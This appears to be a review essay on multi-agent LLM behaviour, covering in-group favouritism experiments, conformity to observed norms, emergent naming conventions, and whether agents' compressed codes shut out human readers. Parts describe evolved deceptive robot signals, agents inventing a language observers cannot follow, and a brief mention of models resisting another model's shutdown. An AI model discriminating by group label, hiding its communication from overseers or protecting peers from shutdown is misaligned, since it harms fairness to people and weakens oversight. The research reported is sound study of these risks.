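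Agents trusted both groups equally, to within 0.008, when the prompts left out the partner's label. When the prompts included it, all six model families favoured their own group, by 0.014 (OLMo) to 0.100 (Qwen3). The agents directed more of their friendly actions at their own group without becoming more hostile overall, so an auditor who only counted compliments and criticisms would have missed the bias. Lee reports the difference in treatment as 5 to 16 percentage points per turn in the abstract, but 6 to 30 in the results section.

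When Lee limited each agent to two cooperative actions or alliance offers in every ten of its turns, the trust gap shrank in all six families. This differs from the human pattern, in which psychologists expect competition for resources to make groups more hostile. Part of the decrease may be mechanical, because the limit removed many of the actions that changed trust the most.

Lee's comparison shows that these agents needed to see a label to discriminate. It can't show that the label alone produced the whole gap, because the agents also saw their trust scores on every turn, and those scores reflected any earlier favouritism. The agents also gave up nothing when they complimented members of their own group.

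The label in Lee's simulation was arbitrary, but the model an AI agent runs on is a real difference that agents could care about. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into groups that had to agree on a leader, or on which members to remove. Everyone won or lost together, so no agent gained by backing its own family. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote and a message to two others.

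The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt each other's votes, and scored how well the clusters matched the model families, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Without family labels, scores stayed between 0.02 and 0.08. When each agent could see everyone's family, scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.53 for choosing a leader and between 0.55 and 0.76 for removing members.

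Del Giudice and colleagues gave every agent a false family name to test whether agents recognised their own family or relied on the names. The agents mostly clustered by false name. They also clustered when the researchers replaced the names with colours such as teal and maroon, which rules out the reputations of particular companies as the cause. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, but this effect was far too small to explain the clusters, and it depended on the true families even when the agents clustered by false name.

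The agents sided with whoever had the right label, even when copies of their own model were present. This counts against the idea that copies of a model band together as relatives do. The behaviour may not be favouritism in the ordinary sense. A group that has to settle on one name out of 25 needs some way to narrow the choice, and the agents may have used the labels for that. If so, it worked badly. In the tasks that required agreement, labelled groups needed about 30 per cent more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. Developers can avoid the problem by not telling agents which models they are working with.

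Some models sometimes refuse to divide points by group. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused in 23.8 per cent of attempts at one version of Tajfel's task, but in only about 2 per cent when researchers gave it a personality to play, whether agreeable or disagreeable. Its remaining answers modestly favoured the in-group, but an average over those answers leaves out the attempts in which the model declined to take sides.

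### Labels when giving costs something

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) is the most thorough study of these questions, covering fifteen OpenAI models, three Claude models and about 4,400 simulated societies. Chen mainly aimed to separate the effect of a label from the effect of what group members have done.

A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Its log recorded what it gave, what it received and which group each agent belonged to. Each agent then made separate test decisions, in which Chen changed one condition at a time. In one version of the test, the agent had to give away all ten points, and in the other it could keep some or all of them.

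Suppose agents A and B are in Blue, C is in Gold, and A is dividing points between B and C. The table shows how many more points B got than C when A ran on GPT-5.6 Terra. For the last four rows, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with a log she wrote herself.

| What A knows | Can A keep points? | B's points minus C's |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels only | No | 9.6 |
| Group labels only | Yes | 2.3 |
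| Labels and ten real rounds | No | 10.0 |
| Labels and ten real rounds | Yes | 10.0 |
| Script in which each group favoured itself | Yes | 9.0 |
| Script in which everyone split evenly | Yes | 0.2 |
| Script in which Blue favoured Gold | Yes | −9.0 |
| Script in which each group favoured itself, but B was stingy to A and C was generous | Yes | −8.9 |

(The figures for labels and real rounds are changes from what A did with neither.)

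When A knew only the group labels and could not keep any points, it gave B almost all of them. When A could keep points, the label effect was only 2.3 points. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models showed a large label effect when they could not keep points, and the median effect among these twelve fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could. All the earlier minimal-group studies of language models that Chen could find used tasks in which the model could not keep points, so their results probably exaggerate how much a label matters.

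Chen also took the prompt for agents who could not keep any points and changed it one phrase at a time. The original included a sentence stating that the points would go to others and that "you receive nothing either way". With that sentence, agents gave all ten points to one side in more than half of their decisions. Deleting it reduced the share to 25 per cent, and letting agents keep points reduced it to zero. Chen thinks that when the choice doesn't affect its own points, being asked to choose between two labelled recipients encourages the model to act out its group membership. The prompt also gives the model no way to tell the recipients apart except by their labels.

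Expected reciprocity can't easily explain this result. Yamagishi's participants stopped discriminating when nobody else's choices could affect their pay, whereas the models discriminated most when the prompt told them they would get nothing.

### What shared history adds

When models had to give up something of their own to give to others, ten rounds together had a much larger effect than the group label. The shared rounds increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and in 11 of them the increase was about 3.5 to 8 points. They had seemed to add little when models gave up nothing by giving, but only because many models were already giving nearly everything to their own group.

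Longer histories had larger effects, up to a limit. GPT-5.6 Terra was close to its limit after two rounds, while GPT-4.1 was still changing after ten. The effect also extended to two newcomers, one from each group, that had not dealt with anyone. History also made agents more generous in general. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a history, but less than 3 with one.

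After Chen hid the group labels, agents still favoured their own group if they had a log of past interactions. They could use the log to look up which group another agent had been in, so Chen gave the other agents new random names that didn't appear there. Favouritism then fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 models. When the labels were visible, changing the names made almost no difference on 11 models. Without labels, the agents had been recognising individuals, whereas earlier researchers had taken this kind of persistence as a sign of lasting group bias. Agents treated unfamiliar agents as members of a group only when a label showed which group they were in.

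### Histories written by the experimenter

Real rounds don't show why history matters. A might have grown attached to Blue, or it might be copying Blue's members. In ordinary histories, both would make A favour B, so Chen wrote histories in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

If A had become attached to Blue, it should have favoured B at least a little after ten rounds in which everyone split their points evenly. The gap was 0.2 points on Terra and no more than 1.6 on any OpenAI model. When the log showed members of Blue favouring Gold, A favoured Gold too on all fifteen OpenAI models and all three Claude models, although the effect was small on GPT-4.1 nano.

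The reversal also addresses a common objection to experiments like these, which is that a model could have learned from textbooks how participants in Tajfel's famous studies are supposed to behave. A model reproducing the textbook result would not follow its own group in favouring the other group.

Chen then tested a case where B's personal record conflicted with its group's. Each group favoured itself, but B had never given A more than 2 points out of 10, while C had given it at least 8. Terra and ten other OpenAI models preferred C. The four smallest models still preferred B, perhaps because they couldn't keep track of individuals well enough. When the labels were visible, some mid-sized models also moved back towards B.

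Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed, use labels to extend it to strangers, and drop it when they know an individual has behaved differently. On this account, the agents have not acquired a group identity. The evidence against fixed in-group loyalty is strong, because a loyal agent should resist a norm of favouring the other group, at least for a while.

The evidence that conformity, meaning copying others, causes this favouritism is weaker. Chen also showed agents either their own past choices or everyone else's from the biased history, but not both. GPT-4.1 favoured its group by 5.4 points when shown only its own choices, 5.8 when shown only other agents' choices, and 6.4 when shown the full history. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models showed favouritism of at least 4.5 points when shown only their own supposed choices. These models were at least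 partly continuing a pattern presented as their own, as language models do with text of all kinds.

Reciprocity could explain some of the rest. The logs covered allocations that the agent had made or received, so an agent in a group that favoured itself had also received most of its points from that group. A person in the same position might repay the group and extend some goodwill to its newest member. In Chen's script about the stingy B and the generous C, most of the models did repay individuals. Showing agents only allocations between third parties would help to separate repaying from copying.

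The effect of history can also depend on the prompt's wording. On GPT-4.1 mini, the effect was 3.8 points, but rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed it. Chen therefore limits the strong version of her claim to nine more capable models, on which the effect stayed above 2 points with every wording. Researchers also disagree about how much any simulated society can reveal about agents at work.

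### Models that did not take sides

A few models showed almost no favouritism after real rounds. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly the same. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the models were impartial.

The scripted histories revealed a difference between them, measured here as points for the in-group member minus points for the out-group member:

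| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Astra and Sonnet 5.5 favoured their own group as readily as other models did once they had seen a biased norm. In the real rounds they started by splitting evenly, and because all the agents in a society ran on the same model, they saw only even splits. Astra is the clearest case of copying others, favouring its group by 5.0 points when it saw only other agents' choices and by 0.2 when it saw only its own. A group of Astra agents might therefore stay fair among themselves but start favouring their own group after joining agents that do, though Chen did not test mixed societies.

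Opus 5.5 fits the conformity account less well. It copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own, which looks like a disposition that works against the in-group. Chen calls this a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, but her experiments can't show where it came from.

### Betrayal, scandal and offers to switch

If agents follow what their group does, their response when a group turns on one of its members should be predictable. Chen tested this by adding five scripted rounds to the real ones. In the scripted rounds, two members of agent A's own group targeted A and the others went along with it. She measured A's point allocations and gave it a questionnaire about how strongly it identified with each group.

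The agents turned away from a group that betrayed them, as people tend to do. On all 15 OpenAI models, agents at first identified more with their own group, but after the betrayal their identification with it fell by 3 to 9 points on a scale from −6 to 6. On 12 models they also gave much less to group members who had taken no part in the betrayal, mostly keeping the points for themselves rather than giving them to the other group. In societies with a neutral third group, more than 90 per cent of betrayed agents on 14 models gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave. On 13 models, no agent did so if it had not been betrayed.

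When another group attacked, some models that had said they would never leave their own group often paid to leave if Chen offered them a way out. In societies with only two groups, leaving would have meant joining the attackers, so staying was poor evidence of loyalty.

Chen then compared ways of repairing the damage. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, Terra's favouritism towards its own group was 2.3 points if nobody had done anything, 6.1 if the offenders had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. A reprimand worked best on 14 models. This fits the conformity account, because a reprimand shows how the group as a whole expects its members to behave. On the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders almost nothing, whichever remedy was used.

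Agents showed something like shame when another member of their group was caught cheating. On all 15 models they reported less pride in the group, and on 14 of them nearly every agent gave up a point to disavow the cheater. Pride in a member's success appeared on only 8 models. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 always gave up a point to disavow the cheater, Sonnet 5.5 did so 12 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 never did.

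People often judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who did the same thing, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. The agents didn't show this effect, and several models were more lenient towards a cheater from their own group. The cheating also barely changed how agents treated the group's other members. Chen had expected agents to become more generous to the whole group after a winner shared a prize, but almost all of them rewarded only the winner. She suggests that a single act changes one agent's reputation, and that establishing a norm takes repeated behaviour.

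Social identity theory also predicts that people in a low-status group will move up if they can. Chen gave three groups very unequal wealth and offered agents a free move to another group. On eight models, no agent accepted, and on six others at most 10 per cent did. Agents in the poorest group usually said they stayed because its members had repaid their support. An invitation from the richest other group made agents on weaker models more likely to move. Every GPT-4o mini agent accepted one, as did 93 per cent of GPT-4o agents, but at most 3 per cent did on six other models and at most 2 per cent on the Claude models.

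In another set of scripts, agents changed groups. When choosing between two strangers, agents on 14 of the 15 models favoured the one with their new group's label. Agents on Terra, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 gave their points to the new group but usually said on the questionnaire that they still felt they belonged to the old one, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown that their behaviour had changed.

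### Humans as the out-group

Agents may also treat AI systems and people as separate groups. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested 64 agents on a thirteen-option version of Tajfel's task. In one set, the middle option gave each recipient 12 points, and each step to the left generally moved a point from the out-group member to the in-group member.

When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice was close to the fourth option, which gave 15 points to the in-group member and 9 to the out-group member. When the researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, choices moved back to the middle, and the difference between in-group and out-group disappeared in all three sets of options.

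The bias returned when Wang and colleagues undermined the agents' belief that the other group was human, even though the current prompt described its members as human. The average choice shifted by between less than one option and more than four, depending on the method. The researchers think models learn a general bias against outsiders from human writing, and separately learn a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when the model believes it is dealing with a person.

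The experiment fits that explanation, but its title is easy to misread. The agents were fair to a group that they believed to be human. They discriminated when they had reason to think the other group consisted of other agents, so they showed the same bias as before and no special hostility to people. But agents that deal with people online often can't tell whether the other party is human, and these results suggest that whether a person is treated fairly could depend on what the agent assumes.

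The agents had nothing to lose in this task, and Chen found that labels have their largest effect in that condition. Nobody has yet shown that the bias, or the fairness towards humans, would be as strong if the agents could keep points for themselves.

### Similar personas and wrong answers

Group membership can also affect whom an agent believes. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents one-sentence personas and had them answer exam-style questions. Each agent first answered alone, then heard from two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a very different persona, before giving a final answer. In the main test, both of the other agents argued for wrong answers, and the researchers counted only agents whose first answer was correct.

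GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B all switched to a wrong answer more often when it came from an agent with a persona similar to their own than when it came from an agent with a different one. The gap was bigger when the two agents' personas differed more in how similar they were to the model's own. To check that better arguments weren't responsible, Lei and colleagues attributed the same wrong answer to one agent or the other, and it was still more persuasive coming from the similar one. The preference almost disappeared when they hid the personas, which showed that the descriptions of the speakers were responsible for the bias.

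With GPT-4o, the bias was stronger in subjects where the model was less accurate to begin with (correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects). Similar agents also had more influence when three dissimilar ones outnumbered them. The best of three remedies was to instruct the agent to ignore identity and judge the arguments on their merits.

An agent playing a persona may trust similar personas because it is imitating a person, and people tend to trust others like themselves. A similar persona might also seem relevant to the question. An agent in the role of a nurse has some reason to listen to another nurse about medicine, though not about astronomy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about role-play than about how agents without personas treat each other, and the agents had no shared history that could have built trust.

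### Preference for text written by models

The agents in all these experiments learned who belonged to which group from a description or a log. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models no such information. They took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person, and had five models write alternative descriptions. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. The researchers showed them each pair of descriptions in both orders, because some models tend to pick the first option.

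A preference for the model's version could just mean that it was better written, so the researchers asked people to choose as well. The table shows how often each chose the item with the model-written description:

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
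| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models favoured model-written text more than people did in five of the six comparisons, and by a wide margin for products. The human figures are rough because they come from only 13 judges, all research assistants. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Laurito and colleagues describe the result as a possible bias against humans as a class. But the models were not told who wrote each text, so the preference must come from the text itself. Models might favour a style because it marks the writer as a member of their own group, or because it resembles the text they predict most easily. In the second case, the preference would not depend on group membership.

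One way to look for something more like group feeling is to check whether each model prefers its own writing to that of other models. Żatuchin (2026) did this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, using Laurito and colleagues' data. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8 per cent of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5 per cent of the time. Across all three kinds of item, and after allowing for differences between the models, the advantage of a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would very probably have detected an advantage of 5 points, but could have missed a smaller one. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and says that readers should take this into account.

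Some other experiments do find that models favour their own output. In one from 2024, models answering a question relied more on background text they had written themselves. Żatuchin points out that such text repeats what the model has already learned, so the model may have relied on it because of its content, not because it recognised the author. Studies in which models grade answers give mixed results. In one, 20 models judged pairs of answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own answers while nine marked them down.

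A preference for model-written prose is much weaker than peer preservation, in which a model resists the shutdown of another model, but it can do harm even if it involves no loyalty to other models. Laurito and colleagues worry that people will have to pay for AI writing help to be considered fairly by AI systems that screen products, papers or job applications. If models share this preference, as Żatuchin's analysis suggests, someone who writes without that help would be at a disadvantage whichever model did the screening.

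## How groups of agents communicate and form conventions

A preference for model-written text doesn't exclude people, because they can read it as easily as models can. Human groups often go further and develop ways of talking that outsiders can't follow. This kind of communication meets four criteria. The signal must carry information that lets the receiver predict something they otherwise couldn't. Its form must be arbitrary, meaning that another sign would have worked as well if everyone had used it. Members must be able to use it while outsiders can't, and members must benefit from it.

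A bird's alarm call carries information about a predator, and the birds that hear it benefit by taking cover. But its form is only partly arbitrary, since many small birds warn of hawks with thin, high whistles that hawks find hard to locate. It also doesn't exclude outsiders, because birds of other species flee when they hear it. Thieves' slang for the police passes all four tests as long as the police don't understand it.

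Suppose agents A and B, which share a database allowance, start writing "E7" for "the service returned an error, so I will wait seven seconds". The label is arbitrary, but it carries information and saves both agents words. Outsiders who can read the log can look up the meaning if A defined "E7" in an earlier message, but without a definition, a person who sees one message on its own won't know what it means.

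### Robots that signalled and robots that hid

Simulated robots that start with no signals can evolve them. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points at the food and lost them at the poison. They could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Producing the light carried no penalty, but drawing others to the food put a robot at a disadvantage because only eight could fit around it.

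Some groups consisted of clones and others of unrelated robots. The researchers chose parents for the next generation by either each robot's own score or its group's score. They ran each combination of group type and selection method in 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

| | Parents chosen by own score | Parents chosen by group score |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Honest signals | Honest signals |
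| Unrelated robots | Deceptive signals | Honest signals |

Clones were honest, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Unrelated robots were honest too if they could become parents only when their whole group did well. When neither condition held, robots lit up far from the food, and others still tended to approach the light. These groups did worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early random flashing was brightest near the food because robots gathered there, so robots evolved to approach blue light before others evolved to exploit this.

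The honest signals were also fairly arbitrary. Among the populations of clones selected by group score, 12 lit up near food and approached blue light, while the other eight lit up near poison and mostly avoided blue light. The populations that signalled food scored higher on average, at about 260 against 197, but no population switched in the last 200 generations because changing only the signal or only the response would have sent robots to the wrong place.

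Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots that competed individually. The blue light became most informative at generation 16. Robots then evolved to switch it off near the food, but they never stopped lighting up there completely. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up at the food lost less and selection against doing so weakened. By the end, about 61 per cent of robots never lit up near food, but 11 per cent lit up there more than half the time.

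A later experiment, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011), found that how often robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were. AI agents may likewise exchange many messages that contain little true or useful information. Relatedness also matters in bacteria. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* found that bacteria that evolved in less related groups showed less activity in a gene for producing a chemical signal.

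None of these robots had a private code, because every robot in the arena could see the light. Reinforcement-learning agents came closer to having one. Researchers trained many of them on referential games, which *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) also uses. In these games, a sender sees several images and describes one, and a receiver must identify it from the message. With four images and four meaningless symbols, there are 24 ways to give each image its own symbol, and all of them work equally well. Agents that start without a language can end up with any of these codes, and someone who hasn't watched them learn can't guess which.

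### How one name spreads

Language models already have a language, so researchers who want to see them create a convention have to give them something without an agreed name. In each round of the naming game, two agents picked at random from a group each choose a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent then sees its partner's choice and adds the round to its memory. No agent gets a reward for agreement across the whole group.

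An example with four agents and two names, Q and M, is enough to show how agreement spreads. Suppose each agent picks a name at random the first time, then uses whichever name its partners have used most often. If there is a tie, it uses the name it saw most recently.

| Round | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A says Q, B says Q | C says Q, D says M |
| 2 | A says Q, C says M | B says Q, D says Q |
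| 3 | A says M, D says Q | B says Q, C says Q |
| 4 | Everyone says Q | Everyone says Q |

M passes from D to C and from C to A. It disappears in round 3 because D has already seen Q twice, so meeting one agent that says M doesn't change D's choice. If the agents remembered only one round, two that disagreed would swap names, and there would always be one agent saying M.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2025). Most groups had 24 agents, which chose from ten letters and remembered five rounds. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a game between two players and never mentioned a group. With every model, the group settled on a single letter, and with all but the oldest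 model it did so by about round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

This is coordination, and neither partner sacrifices anything, since both want to match. The winning letter is a convention but not a code, because it carries no information about anything else and anyone who watched a few rounds could use it.

### Biases that no single agent has

Some letters became the group's convention much more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the names Q and M. The agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in the first round and 48.7 per cent in the second, neither reliably different from half. In the third round, they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

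The cause was that agents responded unevenly to histories that were identical except for swapped names. An agent that had said M to a partner who said Q, then Q to a partner who said M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the names swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. A test of the model's first choice could not have revealed this, because the difference appears only once an agent has a history. Once M had a small lead, agents met it more often in successful rounds, and the lead grew.

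The researchers also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough. For language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent in one Llama 3 case (a single agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2. It took more committed agents to replace a name that groups tended to favour than one they didn't. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

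In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models may have been repeating what their training data said about such games. They gave the rules to 14 models, and most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg added that the program made agreement easier by narrowing an agent's options to the last name that had matched.

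Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the models assumed they were playing with a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first successful name, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different names and the group would never have agreed. If the agents had been reproducing a known outcome, they also shouldn't have given up an established name because a few partners kept using a different one.

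The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour, since there is no textbook rule that M should beat Q, and the favoured letters differed between models. The objection still counts against the stronger claim that the models invented the habit of repeating what works. They probably learned that habit from human writing, but the group-level results don't depend on where it came from.

### What changes as a group grows

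Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the game to much larger groups. With two names and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 histories, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each name after each possible history. They then ran simulations from these records instead of calling the model each time. They tested four models on 11 pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his".

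Groups sometimes exaggerated a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed one that single agents lacked. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups running on different models could also settle on different words even when their single agents had nearly identical preferences. Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

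Larger groups were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups that had to choose between "White" and "African" settled on "African":

| Agents in the group | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can decide which word the group adopts before the model's responses to longer histories have much effect. Chance matters less in a large group, much as it has less influence on which genes spread in a large animal population. Above a critical size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. That size was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A developer who tested ten agents could therefore misjudge how a thousand would behave.

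Large Llama groups were an exception, and often never settled on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and any two could interact. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean only that individual and group preferences differ. A group that reverses its members' bias might do better or worse by human standards.

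Group size can have the opposite effect when each agent has to take in the whole group at once. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2026), every agent started with one of two meaningless options. The simulation picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory and no reward for agreeing, so any agreement came from conformity alone.

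Nearly all the models followed the same formula. Let m be the share of agents choosing one option minus the share choosing the other. The probability that an agent picks the first option is ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. Suppose 60 per cent of a group favours option X, so that m is 0.2. Agents with a β of 0.5 pick X 55 per cent of the time, so its lead shrinks, while agents with a β of 2 pick it 69 per cent of the time, so its lead grows.

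The dividing line is a β of 1. Complete agreement requires a higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as groups got larger. It became too low for complete agreement at about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold for complete agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are little guide to the limits of current ones.

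*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. Models recognised a 75 per cent majority perfectly at every group size, and larger groups made them less accurate only when the lead was small. Bad counting is probably not the whole explanation, since De Marzo and colleagues found that longer lists made little difference when models only had to count. In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time, so it doesn't have more to read in a larger group.

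The researchers compare their results with informal human groups, which typically have 150 to 300 people. People in those groups know each other and have things at stake, but these agents only read a list of choices. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo told Öz (2026) that the results don't show agents can already work together on complex tasks.

### Specialists and conflicting changes

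A group that has agreed on a goal still has to divide the work. Copies of one model start with the same skills, so any specialisation has to come from their instructions or from what happens to them as they work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that received the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source software projects to search for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. Nobody assigned roles, but the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

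Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were in places where the lone agents hadn't been told to look, and within the core code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to search, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefits of talking to each other. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the lone agents found nine that the group missed.

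Building a computer game went much worse. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy world. If an agent looking for flaws misses one, the others can carry on, but a game's parts have to fit together, so one agent's change can break what another has just written. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

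Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files, so they avoided conflicts but didn't collaborate. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files. All the games were still bad, and giving agents fixed roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference.

Similar agents also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Such agreement helps in the naming game, but it is a problem when agents need to do different things.

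Groups also need to pool information that is split among their members. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but most groups failed to use what their members knew, even though the agents shared a language and a goal.

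Some agents were also slow to discount an unreliable source. In another test, an agent made decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Robots in the earlier experiments evolved to pay less attention to an unreliable light, but a language model has to detect the contradictions within a single task.

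### Whether agents' codes shut people out

Language models often don't develop a shorthand on their own. When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other, they settle on names and their descriptions get shorter. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), people shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while pairs of GPT-5 agents played successfully but shortened theirs very little. The agents had less opportunity, since their sessions ended at the first mistake and they mentioned each object only 1.72 times on average. However, they already differed from people at the second mention.

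Models shorten their messages when they are trained with a penalty for length. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe images to people. When they rewarded only success, its messages got 7 per cent longer over a game. When they also penalised length, messages got 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. The listeners were people, so shorter messages can still be clear to humans, but messages shortened for other models can accidentally become unclear to people. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of models formed conventions, as did pairs of people, but mixed pairs did not.

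Carmeli and colleagues compared ordinary descriptions with invented languages. GPT-4o made up words such as "Surfdog" when limited to one word, but almost never did so when allowed two. When they told it to invent an efficient language, it did better than with ordinary English. In a test with pictures of flags, the receiver picked the right image out of ten 89 per cent of the time from invented-language descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79 per cent for English.

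Fifteen people then read the descriptions without a dictionary and chose the right flag 85 per cent of the time from ordinary five-word descriptions and 43 per cent from efficient one-word ones. GPT-4o scored 97 and 71 per cent, but the average for four models was 80 and 47, close to the human figures. People were therefore at much the same disadvantage as any reader that wasn't the same model as the writer. Some of the drop in accuracy must also come from having one word instead of five.

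The models deliberately excluded observers only when the researchers asked them to invent a language that an observer couldn't follow. People found this language even harder to understand. Partners running on the same model could partly understand it without a dictionary, and did so better than other models. This advantage is similar to the one insiders have with slang, though similar training is enough to explain it. To test whether an unfamiliar code is just a by-product of shortening messages, researchers could remove the penalty for long messages and ask the agents for a dictionary. If it is, the agents should return to ordinary language, or the code should at least become readable.

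Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, with more than two million registered accounts according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes an agent on the site that proposed a compressed syntax, which other agents understood, improved and extended to tasks such as controlling household devices. The paper calls this "language encryption" but attributes it to efficiency. "Encryption" is the wrong word because it implies a key that outsiders lack, whereas these agents developed the syntax in publicly accessible posts.

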